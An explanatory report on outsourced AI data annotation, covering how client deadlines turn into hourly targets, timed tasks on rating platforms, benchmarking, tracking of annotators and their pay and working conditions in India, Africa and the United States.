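# Speed, deadlines and guidelines in outsourced data annotation, and how annotators cope

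## What is outsourced data annotation, and who decides what in it?

Data annotation is the work of attaching labels to images, text, sound or video so that engineers can use them to train or test an AI system. A label is a piece of information that a person adds, such as the word "pedestrian" on part of a photograph or a score of 4 out of 5 on a chatbot's answer. The people who do this work, called annotators, follow rules set by others. They choose from a list of categories, called classes, and consult guidelines, the written rules on which class or rating applies to which case. Technology companies typically order labels from an outsourcing firm, which employs or contracts annotators, or from an online platform that hands out tasks to people at home. The company that orders and uses the labels is called the client, or the "requester" in much of the research.

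An annotator might be given a street photograph taken by a camera on a car. Under the guidelines, the annotator must draw a tight rectangle, called a bounding box, around every pedestrian, cyclist, car and traffic sign. The annotator drags the corners of each box into place with the mouse and picks its class, such as "pedestrian", from a list. Most figures are easy to label, but a man pushing a bicycle or a woman's reflection in a shop window is harder, and the guidelines may not cover such cases. A model trained on many thousands of these labelled photographs learns to find pedestrians in pictures that nobody has labelled.

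With text, the annotator is often a rater, someone who judges search results or an AI model's answers. The rater sees a user's question with two chatbot answers and marks the better one. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that a language model first learns from a mass of unlabelled text. Developers then train it on examples that people have labelled, and adjust it using human rankings of its answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) also counts producing new data as annotation, for instance writing a caption for a video. That kind of work has grown a great deal.

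### From the client to the annotator and back

Two studies of Indian firms describe in detail how a batch of data moves through annotation. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, ten people who manage annotation work in several countries and twelve practitioners who use the labels. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours in the summer of 2022 at two centres of a company they call Data Futures. Both teams did their fieldwork before ChatGPT came out, and most of the annotators interviewed labelled images for self-driving cars, so their accounts apply best to salaried image work.

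A batch begins as a set of files with guidelines and a client deadline. At Data Futures, the headquarters in Bangalore wins the project and passes it to one of six centres in smaller cities and towns. A manager there deals with the client, and a team lead under the manager supervises the daily work of eight to ten annotators, typically graduates in their twenties from the surrounding area. Large projects have many such teams and as many as 1,500 annotators.

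In the firms that Wang and colleagues studied, the annotators' day starts with a status check by the lead. The annotators then do their rework, correcting labels from the previous day that reviewers have sent back. Next, the lead hands out new files, which the annotators label image by image or sentence by sentence, each with a daily or hourly target for the number of items to finish. Before the day ends, a more senior annotator carries out the quality check (QC) and returns the errors for correction the next morning. Other reviewers sample the checked files, and a project manager sends the batch to the client. The client may run its own scripts on the batch, and any labels it rejects go back through the same levels of staff to the annotators. Every evening, the centre also sends the client a report of the tasks received, finished and pending, the number of annotators at work, and the hours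 they worked.

### Accuracy and agreement

Whenever a reviewer at Data Futures changed a label, the centre recorded an error against the annotator who had assigned it. An annotator's accuracy rate is the share of their labels that reviewers leave unchanged. If a reviewer changes 4 of 200 labels, the rate is 98 percent, about the level that the firms in the study by Wang and colleagues reached at delivery.

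Agreement is the share of items to which different annotators give the same label. If two people label the same 200 images and choose the same class for 180, their agreement is 90 percent. Anyone can calculate agreement without knowing the correct labels, which largely explains its popularity. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, report that teams often treat agreement as their main sign that labels are good.

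Agreement between annotators is weaker evidence of a correct label than it looks. Suppose a photograph shows a bus shelter with a life-size poster of a man walking. The guidelines require a box round every person but don't cover pictures of people. All three annotators box the man on the poster and label him "pedestrian". The reviewer follows the same guidelines and leaves the boxes alone, so all three also keep a perfect accuracy rate. But the label is wrong for a client who wants a car to brake for people and not for posters. Harvey and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, in which annotators share a false assumption or read an ambiguous instruction the same way. Low agreement can also mislead. Two people rating chatbot answers can prefer different ones without either having made a mistake, so their disagreement is weak evidence of carelessness.

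### Who decides what

The rules don't cover the poster, and annotators don't write them. Classes and guidelines come from the client's side. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) attributes them to small groups of researchers and AI practitioners. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that objects that fit none of the classes go under "no class", and that the client sets the criteria "up to their liking".

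The client also sets the deadline. Team leads turn it into a target using past projects and benchmarking, which is a trial run on new data. At Data Futures, the client had to approve the target before production could start. When tasks arrive unevenly, the client and the centre instead agree on an average handling time (AHT), and the centre compares its annotators' mean time with that figure.

The choice of tool varies more. Some clients supply their own labelling software, some outsourcing firms have built theirs, and others use free programs such as CVAT. Annotators have to work with the tool's faults, whoever supplies it. They can report a crash or a missing option to the team lead, who passes the problem further up if nobody closer to the team can solve it.

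Clients and annotation firms negotiate the price, and the client usually has more bargaining power. All twelve practitioners in the study by Wang and colleagues said they cared most about quality and cost. The head of an annotation company in Nanjing, China, told the newspaper Xinhua Daily that a difference of hundredths or thousandths of a yuan per item now sometimes decides a deal (母, 2026, *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了*). Another manager in the same report put net margins in routine labelling at 3 to 5 percent. A firm with margins that small can't easily hire more people when a deadline tightens. The firm also sets annotators' wages. According to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), outsourcing lets AI producers benefit from data workers' labour without managing them or setting their pay.

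Annotators are therefore left to decide how to label each item, with hardly anyone outside their workplace to ask. Wang and colleagues found no direct channel between annotators and clients. Only one of the twelve practitioners worked for a company that told annotators how their labels had contributed to the model. Annotators who work through platforms can be even further removed from clients. Privacy International cites a 2023 investigation which found that Kenyan annotators on the platform Remotasks did not know it belonged to the American data company Scale AI. Some also did not know what their labels were for, and their projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

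### Centres and platforms

An annotator in a centre has a workplace, a computer provided by the employer, a fixed salary and a human boss. In India the job can also include paid leave and a pension, but managers interviewed by Wang and colleagues said that annotators typically stay for only 12 to 18 months. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) traced 17 large firms, which mostly serve North American and European clients, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Their survey found short-term contracts and routine overwork across companies and countries, but it had only 81 respondents, and officers of a content moderators' union helped to write the questions.

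On platforms, software instead of a boss assigns tasks and monitors the work. The platform treats workers as independent providers, who may be free to log off but have no claim to further work. Workers are usually paid by the task. On the marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, the client sets the price of each task. At Remotasks, former Scale AI employees said, according to Privacy International, that the rate changes with the number of annotators available and how urgently the client wants the work. Many tasks also have a timer. For rating work, the client or platform may set an average estimated time (AET), which can also cap the pay.

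It is not obvious which arrangement is larger. In 2022 Wang and colleagues reported that clients were moving towards firms with salaried staff, because these firms take over training, checking and project management. More recent work still finds most workers on platforms. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes some workers hired by companies and call centres, but most finding tasks through Microworkers, UHRS, Appen or Clickworker. Both can be true, since clients may send difficult projects to firms while far more people pick up occasional tasks online.

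### Paying for volume or for headcount

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found at Data Futures that clients pay outsourcing firms in one of two ways. Under a volume contract, the client buys a fixed amount of work, say 50,000 tasks a day. Under a headcount contract, it buys the full-time work of a set number of annotators, say 75. The type of contract determines who bears the cost of slow work. Under a volume contract, the firm owes the 50,000 tasks however long they take, so it must get any extra hours from its own staff. All the annotators who told Wang and colleagues about working overtime said it was unpaid. Under a headcount contract, the client has already paid for the annotators' hours, so it bears the cost if they work slowly and pays nothing more if they complete extra tasks in that time.

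Headcount contracts also give the client a say in how shifts are staffed. One centre kept nearly 100 annotators on a project for cashierless shops, where they corrected customers' bills when the software failed. Each week the client told the centre how many people it wanted on each shift. The night shift, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Indian time, was usually the biggest because it covered the busy hours in North American shops. The contract did not cover quality checkers, but the centre paid for them itself in the hope of selling the client a larger team later.

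How an annotator is paid is separate from how the firm is paid. A salaried annotator gets the same wage under both contracts, but some company annotators are paid by the piece. 母 describes one in the Chinese city of Xuzhou who draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians in laser scans of roads and earns between a few hundredths of a yuan and a little over a tenth of a yuan per box.

### The work in late 2026

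Simple labelling survives, but software now does much of the first pass. According to the same report, an image that once took an annotator five minutes now takes one, because software draws the boxes and the annotator corrects them. A company chairman in Xuzhou, who has a business interest in the matter, estimated that automatic labelling can replace about 85 percent of the human work in mature fields such as driving and factory inspection. The local trade has plainly shrunk. One Xuzhou firm, founded last year, went from more than a hundred staff to about twenty full-timers. Jiangsu, the surrounding province, still has 132 annotation companies and nearly 19,000 people in the trade.

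Elsewhere, people are still paid very little to draw the boxes. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) follows a student in Yaoundé who spends his evenings in an internet café marking pedestrians, cars and road signs in American and European street scenes for Remotasks. He earns around 500 CFA francs, or about 76 euro cents, for four hours' work. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms at once earned 5 to 25 US cents a task.

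The growth is in rating and writing for language models. Software can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies therefore pay people in those professions to write down what a good answer must contain, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mercor, a start-up that sells such data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among the people whom Mercor and its competitors recruit, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. On December 5, 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* showed 4,968 open roles and a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Advertised rates are not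 earnings, and a board of this kind will miss most of the low-paid piecework. These figures show a shift from drawing boxes on images to working with language, but not what share of all annotation hours has moved.

The sociologist Julián Posada argues in *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, that high hourly rates have not brought secure jobs. The book is about the Venezuelans who became some of the industry's most important workers while their country's economy collapsed. Posada chose Venezuela after a colleague noticed heavy web traffic from there to data-work platforms, and collected the material online because of the pandemic. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* that the platforms, in Posada's account, profit from economic crisis, and that their terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. The experience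 of "Katya", a former journalist and marketing writer in the report by 凤凰网, fits that account. She joined several hundred people on a Mercor project who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced in the chat channel that it was cancelled. Her managers had never named the company that ordered the work, referring to it only as "the client".

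## How does a client's deadline become an hourly target?

The client wants the labels by a certain date, so the outsourcing firm has to work out how fast its annotators must go. Suppose a client sends 50,000 street photographs to a team of 20 annotators who each label for seven hours a day. In ten days the team has 20 × 7 × 10 = 1,400 hours, or 5,040,000 seconds, which leaves about 101 seconds for each photograph. If the client wants the batch in seven days, the team has 980 hours, or about 71 seconds for each photograph.

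Both figures are correct only if every label is right first time. If reviewers send back 10 percent of the photographs, and correcting one takes as long as labelling a new one, the team has the equivalent of 55,000 photographs to label.

| Deadline | Time per photograph | Photographs per annotator per hour | Time per photograph with 10% rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 101 seconds | 36 | 92 seconds |
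| Seven days | 71 seconds | 51 | 64 seconds |

The firm could meet the seven-day deadline and still allow 101 seconds by using 29 annotators, or by keeping the 20 and having them label for ten hours a day instead of seven. More annotators mean more wages and more training. Longer days add no cost where overtime is unpaid. Raising the hourly target also seems to add no cost, at least until work is returned because of errors.

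### The two Indian studies

Most of the evidence on how firms set these numbers comes from the two studies of Indian firms. For *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), Chandhiramowuli spent the 160 hours at Data Futures on four week-long visits to the two centres between June and August 2022. She sat beside annotators in eight teams as they worked, and talked with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers at their desks, over lunch and on the bus. She also recorded nine longer interviews with senior team leads and managers who had been with the organisation for at least five years.

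Wang and colleagues could not watch anyone work because of the pandemic, so they held their interviews by video call between December 2020 and July 2021. The annotators worked for a range of firms, so the study covers more employers than Chandhiramowuli's, but it relies on what people remembered and chose to tell. Chandhiramowuli could see a team lead enforce a target, but only at one company, Data Futures, whose senior managers helped pick the projects she followed. Ding Wang co-wrote both papers, and both grew out of work at Google, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams. Neither study measured how common any practice is.

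### Benchmarking

A centre at Data Futures benchmarks each new type of task before starting the real batch. Annotators work through some of the new data for an hour or so, and the centre counts how many items each finishes. If five annotators finish 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56, the average is 50 an hour, or 72 seconds an item. The manager sends that average to the client for approval, and if the client objects, the two sides discuss it on a call.

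The AHT expresses the hourly target as time per item. A target of 50 items an hour means an AHT of 1.2 minutes, so lowering the AHT to one minute raises the target to 60.

A client's deadline can shape the measurement that is supposed to determine it. In *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, Chandhiramowuli describes the AHT as the figure that determines delivery dates, but adds that clients bargain for a lower AHT because they want their data sooner. In some of the firms that Wang and colleagues studied, the team lead already had the client's requested turnaround time in mind when setting the daily target.

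Clients often ask for more than the trial run delivered. An assistant manager at Data Futures described a team that had been doing 100 tasks an hour. The client suggested that the annotators might now manage more, because its model had since learned from their labels and the next tasks would be slightly different. A senior team lead described a pilot mapping project where his team did 50 tasks an hour in the trial run, but the client held out for 60 to 70. That would have cut the time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. The client said it had worked through some samples itself, but a few samples are an even weaker guide to a full day's work than a trial hour. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues do not say which figure the two sides agreed on.

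For some tasks, people in the industry already quote a time per item before anybody runs a trial. A senior annotation manager in India told Chandhiramowuli that six seconds was the "industry standard" for drawing one bounding box. This is one manager's account, and Chandhiramowuli cites no published standard for it. At that pace, an annotator with 101 seconds per photograph can draw 16 boxes, and one with 71 seconds can draw 11. Each has five seconds left to open the file, search the background for small figures and look anything up in the guidelines. A photograph of a busy junction can easily contain more than 16 people and vehicles.

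### Why managers give way

At monthly and quarterly reviews, managers at Data Futures proposed larger teams and new projects to the same clients whose targets they were resisting. They had good reason to expect more work from existing clients. One of the two centres began its first e-commerce project in 2012 with five annotators, and ten years later more than 1,500 worked for that client. Its newest project came from a contact at the client who had moved to another team and wanted to keep working with the centre. A manager who refuses to go above 50 an hour risks losing that kind of growth, and according to Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, the managers knew this.

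How much the firm gains from a higher target depends on its contract, although the study does not analyse targets in these terms. Under a headcount contract, the firm gains only the hope of future business. Under a volume contract, it gains directly because the same work takes fewer hours. For example, 50,000 tasks take 1,000 hours at 50 tasks an hour, but 833 at 60. The firm's main reason to resist a higher target is then the risk of promising a pace its annotators can't keep and delivering late.

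Fear of losing the client also reaches the annotators. For *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) carried out 46 interviews with workers and managers at Sama, an annotation company with centres in Kenya and Uganda. They argue that small differences in unit cost can move a contract to the other side of the world. One worker said that anyone who complained of fatigue was reminded that "if the client pulls out you are out of a job". Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, found a similar response at a centre in the Philippines run by the annotation company Appen, where a worker said managers answered complaints about the workload with "The client is the client; they pay us".

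### Averages, and targets that rise

Other firms set the target without asking the client to approve a trial run. Wang and colleagues describe two common methods, neither of which gives annotators a say in the target. A firm may pick its best, mid-ranked and worst annotators by past speed and accuracy, give them a random sample of the new data, and average what they complete in an hour or a day. Or it may give the sample to a whole team and average the team's output.

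If a team's average speed is used as the minimum, a good part of the team will fall behind on an ordinary day, even when nobody is slacking, unless everyone works at nearly the same speed. Suppose the three annotators in the first method complete 70, 50 and 30 images an hour, so the target becomes 50. The fastest annotator has time to spare, while the slowest needs 11 hours and 40 minutes to finish the 350 images required in seven hours.

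Sama has since automated this method. In an assessment that draws on interviews with 32 workers, Fairwork (2025) reports that the company introduced software to calculate daily targets from average team performance. The aim was to keep targets in line with standard working hours and to require evidence for any change. This is better than a manager making up a number, but the result depends on which hours are included in the average. Workers told Fairwork that meeting targets and doing rework could fall outside their paid hours, and Sama responded by changing its overtime policy to count compulsory activities as working time. If annotators finish their daily count in an extra hour that nobody records, the software will count nine hours' output as eight hours' work and base the next target on it.

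Firms also commonly raised the target as soon as most annotators could reach it, according to Wang and colleagues. One annotator's target rose from 30 images a day to 40 the next week, then to 50, and finally to 65. In a day with seven hours of labelling, that cuts the time per image from 14 minutes to about six and a half. The target for the senior annotators who checked the images stayed at 250 a day.

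Part of such a rise is reasonable. People get faster as they learn the tool and the guidelines, so a target from the first week would be too low by the second month. One annotator in the study became much quicker after working out the software's keyboard shortcuts over two weeks. But if a firm raises the target whenever most of the team can meet it, the target will keep rising until many of them can't. Those who beat the target received praise in a meeting or an email, but no bonus, so an annotator who found a faster method could expect little from it except a higher target. When the researchers asked what happened to people who fell short, the annotator with the 65 images said that managers made no comment, but "it will be assigned for us now, so we need to complete".

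Reports from Kenya describe similar pressure on people who review online content. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, a man it calls Lawrence recalls that his hourly task target and the required accuracy both went up. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises a Rest of World investigation into Kenyans who label videos for Chinese companies. Their workload could reach 26,000 videos per person per day, and a whole team could lose its jobs for missing the quota. If that figure is right, even a twelve-hour day leaves only 1.7 seconds per video, too little time to watch them normally. Both reports relay workers' own accounts, which show how high a quota can go but not what is typical.

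### How centres enforce the target

At Data Futures, the end-of-day report to the client gave only totals for the whole project. To make sure those totals would look right by evening, the centre used an hourly tracker on almost every project. This was usually a shared spreadsheet where annotators entered how many tasks they had finished in the past hour. Team leads announced the end of each hour and reminded people to fill it in. One told a team with a target of 25 that "only if you have done 25 per hour, you can leave" for lunch. Raters on platforms are more likely to see the limit as a timer or an AET attached to the task.

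Trackers can help managers spot problems early. Managers can see from a low count, within the hour, that the tool is running slowly or that an annotator has misunderstood something. A junior team lead on a project that matched products from different online shops used the tracker to predict mistakes. If annotators with a daily target of 250 products had matched only 30 or 40 in the morning, he expected them to rush through the remaining 200 or more in the afternoon and make more errors. However, the spreadsheet had no column for the time annotators spent helping colleagues with difficult items.

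On the project for cashierless shops, where an annotator might get six tasks in one hour, 20 in the next and then 15, the centre tracked the AHT instead. At the end of each day, a support team downloaded every completed task and calculated the mean time for each type of task and each annotator. The next day's report showed times at or below the one agreed with the client in green, and longer times in red.

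Chandhiramowuli and colleagues include an example of such a report, covering one week in July 2022. The agreed time for checking a customer's bill is 4.9 minutes, and the task appears in red on all seven days, with means between 5.6 and 7.2 minutes. The researchers changed the task names and times to protect the client's confidentiality, so the example shows how a report is laid out, but not how long the real tasks took or how often the team missed its targets.

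The counts then fed into each annotator's performance score, which ran from 1 to 4 and combined productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". For goodwill, managers considered whether the annotator followed instructions, volunteered for tasks, helped teammates and adapted to changing demands, and how often they asked for time off. An annotator who met every hourly target could still lose marks for taking unplanned leave.

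Sama measured work by the minute. When Muldoon and colleagues visited in April and May 2023, employees worked ten-hour days, including one hour of breaks. Software recorded whether they were productive, idle, looking at another website or in the bathroom. Team leads sometimes expected workers who missed the day's target to stay for an unpaid hour, and those who kept missing it during the week could be required to work five or six unpaid hours on Saturday. Continued poor performance could lead to a formal improvement plan and, within six weeks, dismissal. Many workers were on contracts of one to three months, which managers could also simply let expire. Sama changed some of its practices after the research, but workers interviewed for Fairwork's later assessment still described formal warnings for missed targets.

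Some projects at Appen's Philippine centre measured "tool time", the time an annotator spends submitting tasks. After two minutes without activity, the system began to record idle time. Annotators on these projects had to log eight hours of tool time, and on certain projects their two paid 15-minute breaks depended on completing the full eight hours. The deadline calculation depends heavily on what counts as a working hour. With eight hours of labelling a day instead of seven, the ten-day deadline seems to allow 115 seconds per photograph instead of 101, but the extra 14 seconds come out of the annotators' breaks.

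In a Fairwork survey of Appen workers, one in five respondents struggled to meet their targets, and supervisors reprimanded them when they failed. The 129 respondents were volunteers and made up about 9 percent of the workforce, so the true share could be higher or lower. Taken at face value, the result means most workers coped with their targets, as one would expect if those targets came from an average.

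### What a trial hour misses

A trial hour measures how fast annotators work when they have just started. A senior manager at Data Futures headquarters complained that clients do not acknowledge what happens when annotators repeat the same task day after day: "you cannot keep delivering the same count". If an annotator labels 50 images in the first hour and slows by 5 percent each hour after that, the total after seven hours is about 302, not the 350 expected from the trial. The missing 48 images would take nearly another hour and a half. The 5 percent is invented, since neither Indian study measured how much annotators slow down. Tiredness can also affect the labels. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of how to balance cost and quality in annotation, notes that people's ability to answer correctly varies with how long they have worked without a rest.

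Annotators in a trial are new to the data and will get faster, which a firm can correct for by raising the target later. Fatigue has the opposite effect, but Data Futures had no figure for it, so it had no comparable evidence to argue for a lower target.

Hard items can also distort the result. Suppose nine photographs in ten take one minute and the tenth, a crowded crossing at night, takes five. The true average is 84 seconds, or 43 photographs an hour. If a trial of 50 photographs includes two hard ones instead of the expected five, the average falls to about 70 seconds and the target rises to 51 or 52 an hour. With random sampling, about one in nine trials of that size will contain two or fewer hard photographs. A larger sample mostly fixes this problem, but it doesn't account for fatigue unless the trial also lasts a full day.

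At the firms in the study by Wang and colleagues, the morning's rework did not count towards the daily target. In the ten-day example, each annotator has to finish 250 new photographs a day. An annotator who also has to correct 25 of yesterday's photographs, at 92 seconds each, spends the first 38 minutes of the day on work that the tracker does not count. Reading time is also easy to leave out. Partnership on AI's *Data enrichment guidelines* (2022) advise clients who pay by the task to include time for reading instructions, training and reviewing one's own work when they use a pilot to estimate how long a task takes. The advice concerns fair pay, but a salaried annotator's target needs to allow for this time too.

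Some targets don't account for how long a task takes. An annotator who worked on road scenes told Wang and colleagues that the target number of images was the same for bounding boxes as for semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel in the image to a class. Drawing a box takes a few drags of the mouse, while segmentation requires tracing the edges of the road, the pavement and every tree. Several annotators said they preferred "easy tasks", which the researchers attributed to the targets rather than laziness. A separate trial of each technique would have shown the difference within an hour, so the fault lies with firms that skip benchmarking or disregard its results.

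### The client's case for a fixed target

Clients have sound reasons to want a number and to hold the firm to it, because their engineers can't train or test a model until enough labels have arrived. *MAFA* (2025), a paper on automated annotation at the bank JP Morgan Chase, describes the delay from a client's side. The bank's five full-time annotators labelled about 3,000 customer messages a day between them, and annotation cycles of six to eight weeks held up improvements to its models. The paper presents software meant to take over much of this work, so it may overstate how slow the old system was. Still, no hourly target could have let the bank's annotators keep up. More than 30,000 new messages came in every day, and each annotator would have had to label one every four seconds, so the bank needed far more people or a different method.

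A client also can't see how hard the annotators are working, and under a headcount contract the firm has reason to want a target its staff can reach comfortably. Agreeing on a target gives the client some protection against paying for idle hours. The firm can also plan shifts around the target and point to it if the client later asks for more.

Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) make this case most carefully in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide that grew out of a workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg. They recommend setting targets for both the time per item and the total number of items, and say that clients may need these statistics to check whether an outsourcing firm is keeping to its contract. They also write that "quality must always be the primary metric for any workforce" and warn against pressing annotators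 to rush. They note that paying per item may encourage speed, while a flat rate combined with quality measures may encourage better labels.

In their guide, Tseng and colleagues recommend basing a target on more than a one-hour trial. They want managers to use data from both the pilot and the training period, allow for the difficulty of the data and the mechanics of the tool, and revise the target as annotators learn. They also say that a target should always account for time lost to technical faults or to waiting for the client's answers. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe a day when the annotation tool at Data Futures was down for three hours, which the centre explained to the client in a single line below the day's figures. An annotator at Appen told Fairwork that managers expected overtime when a power cut or a failed internet connection kept his team from reaching its tool time.

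## What changes when the timer is built into the task?

An hourly target lets an annotator make up lost time. In the earlier batch, nine photographs in ten need one minute each and the tenth, the crowded crossing, needs five. An annotator who finishes all ten in 14 minutes is on pace for a target of 43 an hour, and no one checks the time spent on the crossing. On many rating platforms, however, each task has its own time limit. A rater given the average of 84 seconds per photograph would finish nine early but run out of time on the tenth.

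This limit is usually the average estimated time (AET), which the client or the platform sets for a whole type of task. The software records how long each task takes, so nobody has to fill in an hourly spreadsheet. Platforms have a fair reason to limit the time on a task, since a rater who opens one and leaves it unfinished holds up work that somebody else could do.

### What happens when the time runs out

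Some employers keep paying the hourly wage but hold the slow task against the rater. Others may stop paying once the AET is reached. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of data workers in the United States, includes an account from a worker at Telus, an outsourcing firm that supplies raters for Google products. The worker had to check that YouTube videos did not break the rules. The AET was five minutes, but a video could last three hours. The worker said that ten minutes spent on a video would earn only five minutes' pay, but began the explanation with "I think", so this is a rater's understanding of the payroll and not a rule that Telus has confirmed.

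Under such a cap, a task allotted five minutes at $15 an hour pays $1.25 however long it takes. A rater who needs ten minutes per task earns $7.50 an hour, 25 cents above the federal minimum wage in 2025.

| What the platform pays for | Pay for a ten-minute task with a five-minute AET | Pay per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| All the time worked | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| Time up to the AET | $1.25 | $7.50 |
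| Nothing, because the task has expired | $0 | $0 |

Even an accurate AET costs raters money if the platform uses the average as the most it will pay for any one task. In the ten-photograph example, a platform that pays for actual time up to 84 seconds would pay for nine minutes on the easy ones and 84 seconds on the crossing. That is 10.4 minutes' pay for 14 minutes' work, or $11.14 an hour instead of $15. If the platform paid for 84 seconds on every photograph, even those finished sooner, the extra pay on the easy ones would make up for the crossing and the rate would stay at $15. The Telus worker described only what happens when a task runs over.

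Other tasks pay nothing once the time is up. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, told the same researchers that some tasks expired unpaid after a maximum of an hour. For others, workers had two hours to make an AI model fail, a test known as adversarial probing, and lost the pay for both hours if they didn't manage it. If a worker succeeds three times in four, takes 80 minutes over each success and spends the full two hours on the failure, they work six hours and are paid for four. Their hourly rate drops from $15 to $10. The worker's income also falls as the model improves, because a better model takes longer to break.

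Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes tools that passed his task to someone else if he went over the expected time. He had left a government job, where he told his staff to check their work two or three times, and took up AI training out of curiosity. He matched images, reviewed the output of AI models and wrote some prompts, and found he had to rush even though he was quick with a computer. The manager of a shop where he also worked could tell an efficient employee from one trying to look efficient, but the software calculated his performance from his times alone. This is one man's experience, but it points to a real difference from the centres in India. When the tool at Data Futures failed for three hours, the centre could at least explain the low count to the client.

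### What American raters report

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, carried out the 2025 study with TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them over Zoom for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

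Of these respondents, 69 percent had to meet AETs, which would be about 110 people. More than half of that group said the AETs were often too short for them to complete the task accurately, and many escalated or skipped tasks for that reason. Respondents also complained about unclear instructions, which use up part of the allotted time.

No one knows how many people in the United States do this work, so the researchers had no list to draw a random sample from. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey that a union has posted, and both organisations campaign for better conditions. Their report also mistakenly describes 31 percent as "nearly a quarter" and gives the share of independent contractors as both 19 and 23 percent. The survey is good evidence that short AETs are a common complaint at several companies, but it can't show what share of American raters have them. Even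 in this sample, a large minority of the people with AETs did not say their AETs were often too short.

Raters often don't know how much a slow task will matter. Only 14 percent of respondents said their employer had made the standards they had to meet to keep their good standing completely clear. One interviewee, who worked on Google projects for Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies people to GlobalLogic, called the AET "the almighty driver". This contractor never knew whether colleagues were faster or slower, and saw people exhaust themselves trying to stay ahead. At Data Futures, annotators could at least see their target and knew that meeting it was enough for that hour.

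Workers who miss a standard can lose more than the pay for one task. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, outsourcing firms and platforms often use automated systems to flag workers who miss their metrics, and may suspend them until they pass a new test. Thirty-one percent of survey respondents had been suspended, and 88 percent of those were not paid during the suspension. The survey did not separate suspensions for slowness from those for other reasons.

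### Waiting, training and tests

A timer starts when a rater opens a task, so it doesn't count the time spent waiting for one. Eighty-five percent of respondents had to be on call when no tasks were available. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for this time. Fifty-three percent took unpaid tests to qualify for work, and 26 percent had unpaid training. One worker on several platforms pointed out that a person can pass an unpaid test and get no work from it.

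A rater's effective hourly pay is total earnings divided by all the hours the job takes up, including unpaid ones. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours. A rater at both medians earns $435 a week, which works out to $13.59 an hour with three unpaid hours of waiting and $11.76 with eight. Both figures are below Missouri's minimum wage at the time, which a Telus rater there gave as $13.75. Independent contractors, however, have no legal right to a minimum wage.

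Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their effective pay, and 16 of them (73 percent) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are earning too little are the most likely to do this calculation, so we can infer little from this percentage about everyone else. The figures for waiting time are more useful because they don't depend on raters having calculated anything.

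### Google's raters

In 2023, Google's raters already had as little as three minutes to check an answer from Bard, the company's chatbot at the time, according to documents Alba (2023) obtained for the Bloomberg article *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. Alba also spoke to six of Google's contract workers, who were employed by outsourcing firms including Appen and Accenture. Some of these workers earned only $14 an hour.

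Three minutes is less unreasonable if the rater has little to check. In its guidelines, Google told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and said that judging helpfulness did not require a rigorous fact check. But the same guidelines included an example about evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater without medical training would probably need most of the three minutes just to find a reliable page on the subject.

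In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, warned Congress in a letter that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took their time. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. It also said its suppliers decide their workers' pay, hours and tasks. Appen did not answer Bloomberg's questions, so it is unclear which company enforced the limit, or how.

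Much of the later evidence concerns GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that employs some of Google's raters directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, including Digitive. In 2024 half a dozen people who had worked there on Google's AI told The Christian Science Monitor that the company had not treated them as respected professionals. In February 2025 a labour complaint alleged that GlobalLogic had fired Ricardo Levario, a task lead, for raising pay issues. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint said that the dismissal had made co-workers less willing to exercise their rights. Raters who fear being fired for talking about pay are also unlikely to object to the time limits on their tasks.

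The Guardian reported in September 2025 that a GlobalLogic rater's time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Other reports put the limit at ten minutes, and a Digitive contractor in the study by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had five minutes for each fact-checking task. These figures come from different people, perhaps on different kinds of task, so they don't prove that the limit for the same task fell from 30 minutes to five.

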